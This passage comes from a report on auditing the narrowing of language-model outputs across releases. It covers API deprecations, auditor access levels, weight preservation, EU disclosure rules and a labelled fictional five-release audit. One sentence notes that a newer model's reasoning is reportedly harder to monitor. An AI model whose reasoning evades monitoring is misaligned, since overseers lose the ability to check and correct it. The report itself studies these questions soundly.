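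The API version can determine which settings are available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version dated 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k. To repeat an old test of Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0.5, an auditor would have to use an earlier API version.

Auditors should also keep their own copies of everything. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for customers' stored reusable prompts and for its Evals dashboard, which is now read-only.

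### What each level of access can establish

| Question | Public service | Open weights | Developer-internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What range of answers do users get? | Yes | Only for the auditor's own setup | Yes |
| How likely is a given human passage? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Can the auditor repeat the test in five years? | Only if the provider still offers the model | Yes | Only if the developer kept the weights |
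| At which training stage did the range fall? | No | Only if the developer published checkpoints | Yes, if the developer kept checkpoints |
| Did AI text in the pretraining data cause the fall? | No | Only through new training runs on open data | Yes, through new training runs |

An auditor with only public access can show that users get a narrower range of outputs than before, which is the finding that matters most to them. Open weights let the auditor compute exact probabilities and rerun the model without limit, but a local copy may behave quite differently from the service, as Nemotron did in the census.

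For a closed model, an auditor can establish the cause only with internal access, and the developer controls what the auditor sees. As a compromise, the auditor could write the tests, and the developer could run them on internal checkpoints and hand over the raw outputs. The developer could also publish a hash of each checkpoint at release, which is a short code computed from the file. An inspector could later use the hash to confirm that the developer had tested the right checkpoint.

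### Retired models

For the expanded census, Parikh planned 80,640 requests and ran 78,708. Most of the missing 1,932 belong to models that had left the catalogue before the test set grew from 31 prompts to 96. The shortfall matches three models that answered only the original 31 prompts, four times each, since 3 × (768 − 124) = 1,932. One of the three is Claude 3 Haiku, the earliest Claude model in the census, so the Claude series has no starting point on the 65 newer prompts. Anthropic had retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own platforms in April 2026, before the census began in July, so Parikh presumably reached it through a partner company, since partners set their own retirement dates.

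More of the models studied in this literature will soon be withdrawn. GPT-5, which had the widest range of claims in Wright and colleagues' study, leaves OpenAI's standard API on 11 December 2026, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, will be retired on 22 January 2027.

A company can also remove a model from a consumer product before removing it from the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026, 11 months before its API shutdown. During those months an auditor could still test the model through the API, but not within ChatGPT, which has its own hidden instructions.

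Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. An auditor can use this time to run the old model on the newest prompts and under its successor's settings, and to collect far more answers than a routine audit needs. If the auditor has stored only 200 answers when the old model is retired, nobody can collect the rest of the 4,700 needed to detect an answer's frequency falling from 1% to 0.5%.

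Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. It also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly in-house from then on. It doesn't mention base models or intermediate checkpoints, which an auditor would need to find where diversity was lost. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and preserves the transcripts, but these can't replace the thousands of answers to fixed prompts that an audit needs.

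Keeping the weights doesn't give outsiders access to them. Anthropic says that retiring models restricts research on them, but that the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. It has made one exception so far. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the model, which retired on 5 January 2026, remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service and, on request, to others through the API. Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for every model.

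OpenAI's deprecation policy does not mention preserving weights, but it does say that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's commitments, when announced, went beyond anything he had seen from other labs. Open-weight models are less likely to be lost because anyone can keep a copy.

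### What disclosure rules require

The EU's main guidance for developers of general-purpose models is a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) neither requires nor recommends measuring output diversity, whether for one release or across several.

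Some of its requirements would still help an audit. Developers of the most advanced models must give the EU's AI Office a report that compares evaluation scores across model versions, lists the topics on which the model should refuse, and includes the system prompt. They must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An answer that makes up 1% of outputs would appear in a set of five samples only about 5% of the time. Evaluators can get raw model outputs and relevant training data where appropriate.

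All of this applies to systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. When developers look for further systemic risks, they must also consider risks to freedom of information and non-discrimination, so a developer could include narrowing but is not required to. Developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so most of the report stays with the AI Office.

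The *Model Documentation Form* in the code's transparency chapter has fields for release dates, parent models, training stages and the methods used to make synthetic data, but none for output diversity. The form suggests a hash as evidence of a model's identity if the developer distributes the files, or a web address if the model is a service. A web address can't show whether the weights behind it have changed. Authorities can request the completed form, but the public has no right to see it.

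Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's market launch. The code does not require them to keep the model itself. Samwald and colleagues' chapter requires developers to protect unpublished weights until they release or securely delete them, so a regulator could have a detailed description of a model that nobody can run.

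The law requires a public summary of training data, including from developers of open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to state whether they trained the model on synthetic data made by them or for them, and which models produced it, but not the proportions. This requirement doesn't cover AI-written pages that a crawler collected. A summary could therefore show that a release was trained on another model's answers, but not how much AI text its pretraining data contained. The notice mentions the diversity of the training data, not of the model's outputs.

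Developers already compare some behavior across releases in their safety documents. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers could report a diversity score in the same way. Parikh's impression is that none of the measures developers optimize for at release tracks this kind of narrowing.

### An illustrative audit of five releases

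The lineage and figures in this example are fictional. An outside auditor with access only to the public service asks each release 120 short questions (30 on health and 90 on other topics), 200 times each. Software sorts the answers into classes by embedding similarity. Tail retention is the combined share of a release's answers that match a fixed list of rare human answers, as a percentage of the same share in release 1.

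Before testing release 2, the auditor publishes two limits relative to release 1. The modal share may rise by at most 5 percentage points, and tail retention must stay at or above 80%. A release passes only if the whole 90% interval for each measure is within its limit. With 120 questions, the interval extends about 2 points either side of the estimate for the modal share and 5 points for tail retention. The anchors are 200 pairs of answers that people have labelled as different.

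| Release | Embedding model | Modal share | Tail retention | Anchor pairs wrongly merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 40% | 100% | 4 |
| 2 | Old | 41% | 97% | 4 |
| 3 | New | 48% | 78% | 19 |
| 3, rescored | Old | 41% | 96% | 4 |
| 4 | Old | 48% | 87% | 4 |
| 5 | Old | 50% | 60% | 4 |

Release 2 passes both limits. Before scoring release 3, the auditor switches to a new embedding model, which wrongly merges 19 of the 200 anchor pairs, where the old one merged 4. Some rare answers now count as common ones, so release 3 seems to fail, with the modal share up 8 points and tail retention at 78%. Because the auditor kept the old embedding model and all the outputs, rescoring release 3 takes an afternoon. The modal share is then 41% and tail retention is 96%, so the release passes. Without those records, the auditor could have reported only that the scores were not comparable.

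For release 4, the auditor goes back to the old embedding model, and the modal share rises to 48%. The anchors haven't changed, so the rise needs another explanation. The developer has announced that answers to health questions should now start by recommending a doctor or pharmacist. The auditor uses the policy's wording to separate the health questions from the rest before looking at their scores.

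| Release | Modal share, health | Modal share, other | Tail retention, health | Tail retention, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 66% | 42% | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 43% | 66% |

Between releases 3 and 4, the modal share rose by 25 points on health topics and by 1 point on other topics, a difference of 24 points (95% interval 18 to 30). The two groups were level before the policy, and the new most common answer is the recommendation the policy describes. The auditor therefore reports probable policy narrowing and records that the release exceeded the modal limit.

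A narrow probe, in which the user says that the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, tests whether the policy does harm. Release 3 suggested a telephone helpline or another practical alternative in 88% of its answers, but release 4 did so in only 52%. The auditor reports this as a loss for people in that position and recommends an exception to the policy. Clinicians and the developer should decide whether the policy is worth keeping for everyone else.

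In release 5, tail retention falls to 60%, with an interval of 55% to 65%, so the release clearly fails the tail limit. Both groups have lost about the same proportion of what release 4 retained, 32% on health and 31% on other topics. The auditor works through the possible explanations:

1. **The instrument.** The anchor result hasn't changed. People also label pairs from release 5's own answers, and the software merges different ones no more often than before.
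2. **The settings.** The provider has raised the default reasoning effort. Release 4 is still available, and under the new default its tail retention on other topics drops from 95% to 91%. In this order of comparison, the settings explain 4 of the 29 points lost.
3. **Fewer mistakes.** Reviewers had already confirmed that every answer on the list was valid, so the model has not simply stopped making errors.
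4. **A policy on particular topics.** The equal losses make this unlikely, though an unpublished instruction about answers in general could affect both groups.

The remaining explanations are AI text in the pretraining data, synthetic examples in post-training, an unintended effect of the reward, and a general instruction. In its notes, the developer mentions both a new base model and a new post-training recipe. In its training summary, it confirms that it used synthetic data but gives no amounts. The auditor can't separate these causes through the public service, so they ask the developer to score the listed rare answers on the base models of releases 4 and 5. The scores would show whether the loss began in pretraining.

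The developer declines. The auditor reports that release 5 has lost more of the tail than the limit allows, that the new settings explain a small part of the loss, and that the main cause is undetermined. The evidence is not enough to call the loss collapse. Release 4 is due to retire in 60 days, so before then the auditor collects another 5,000 answers to each of the ten questions with the largest losses.
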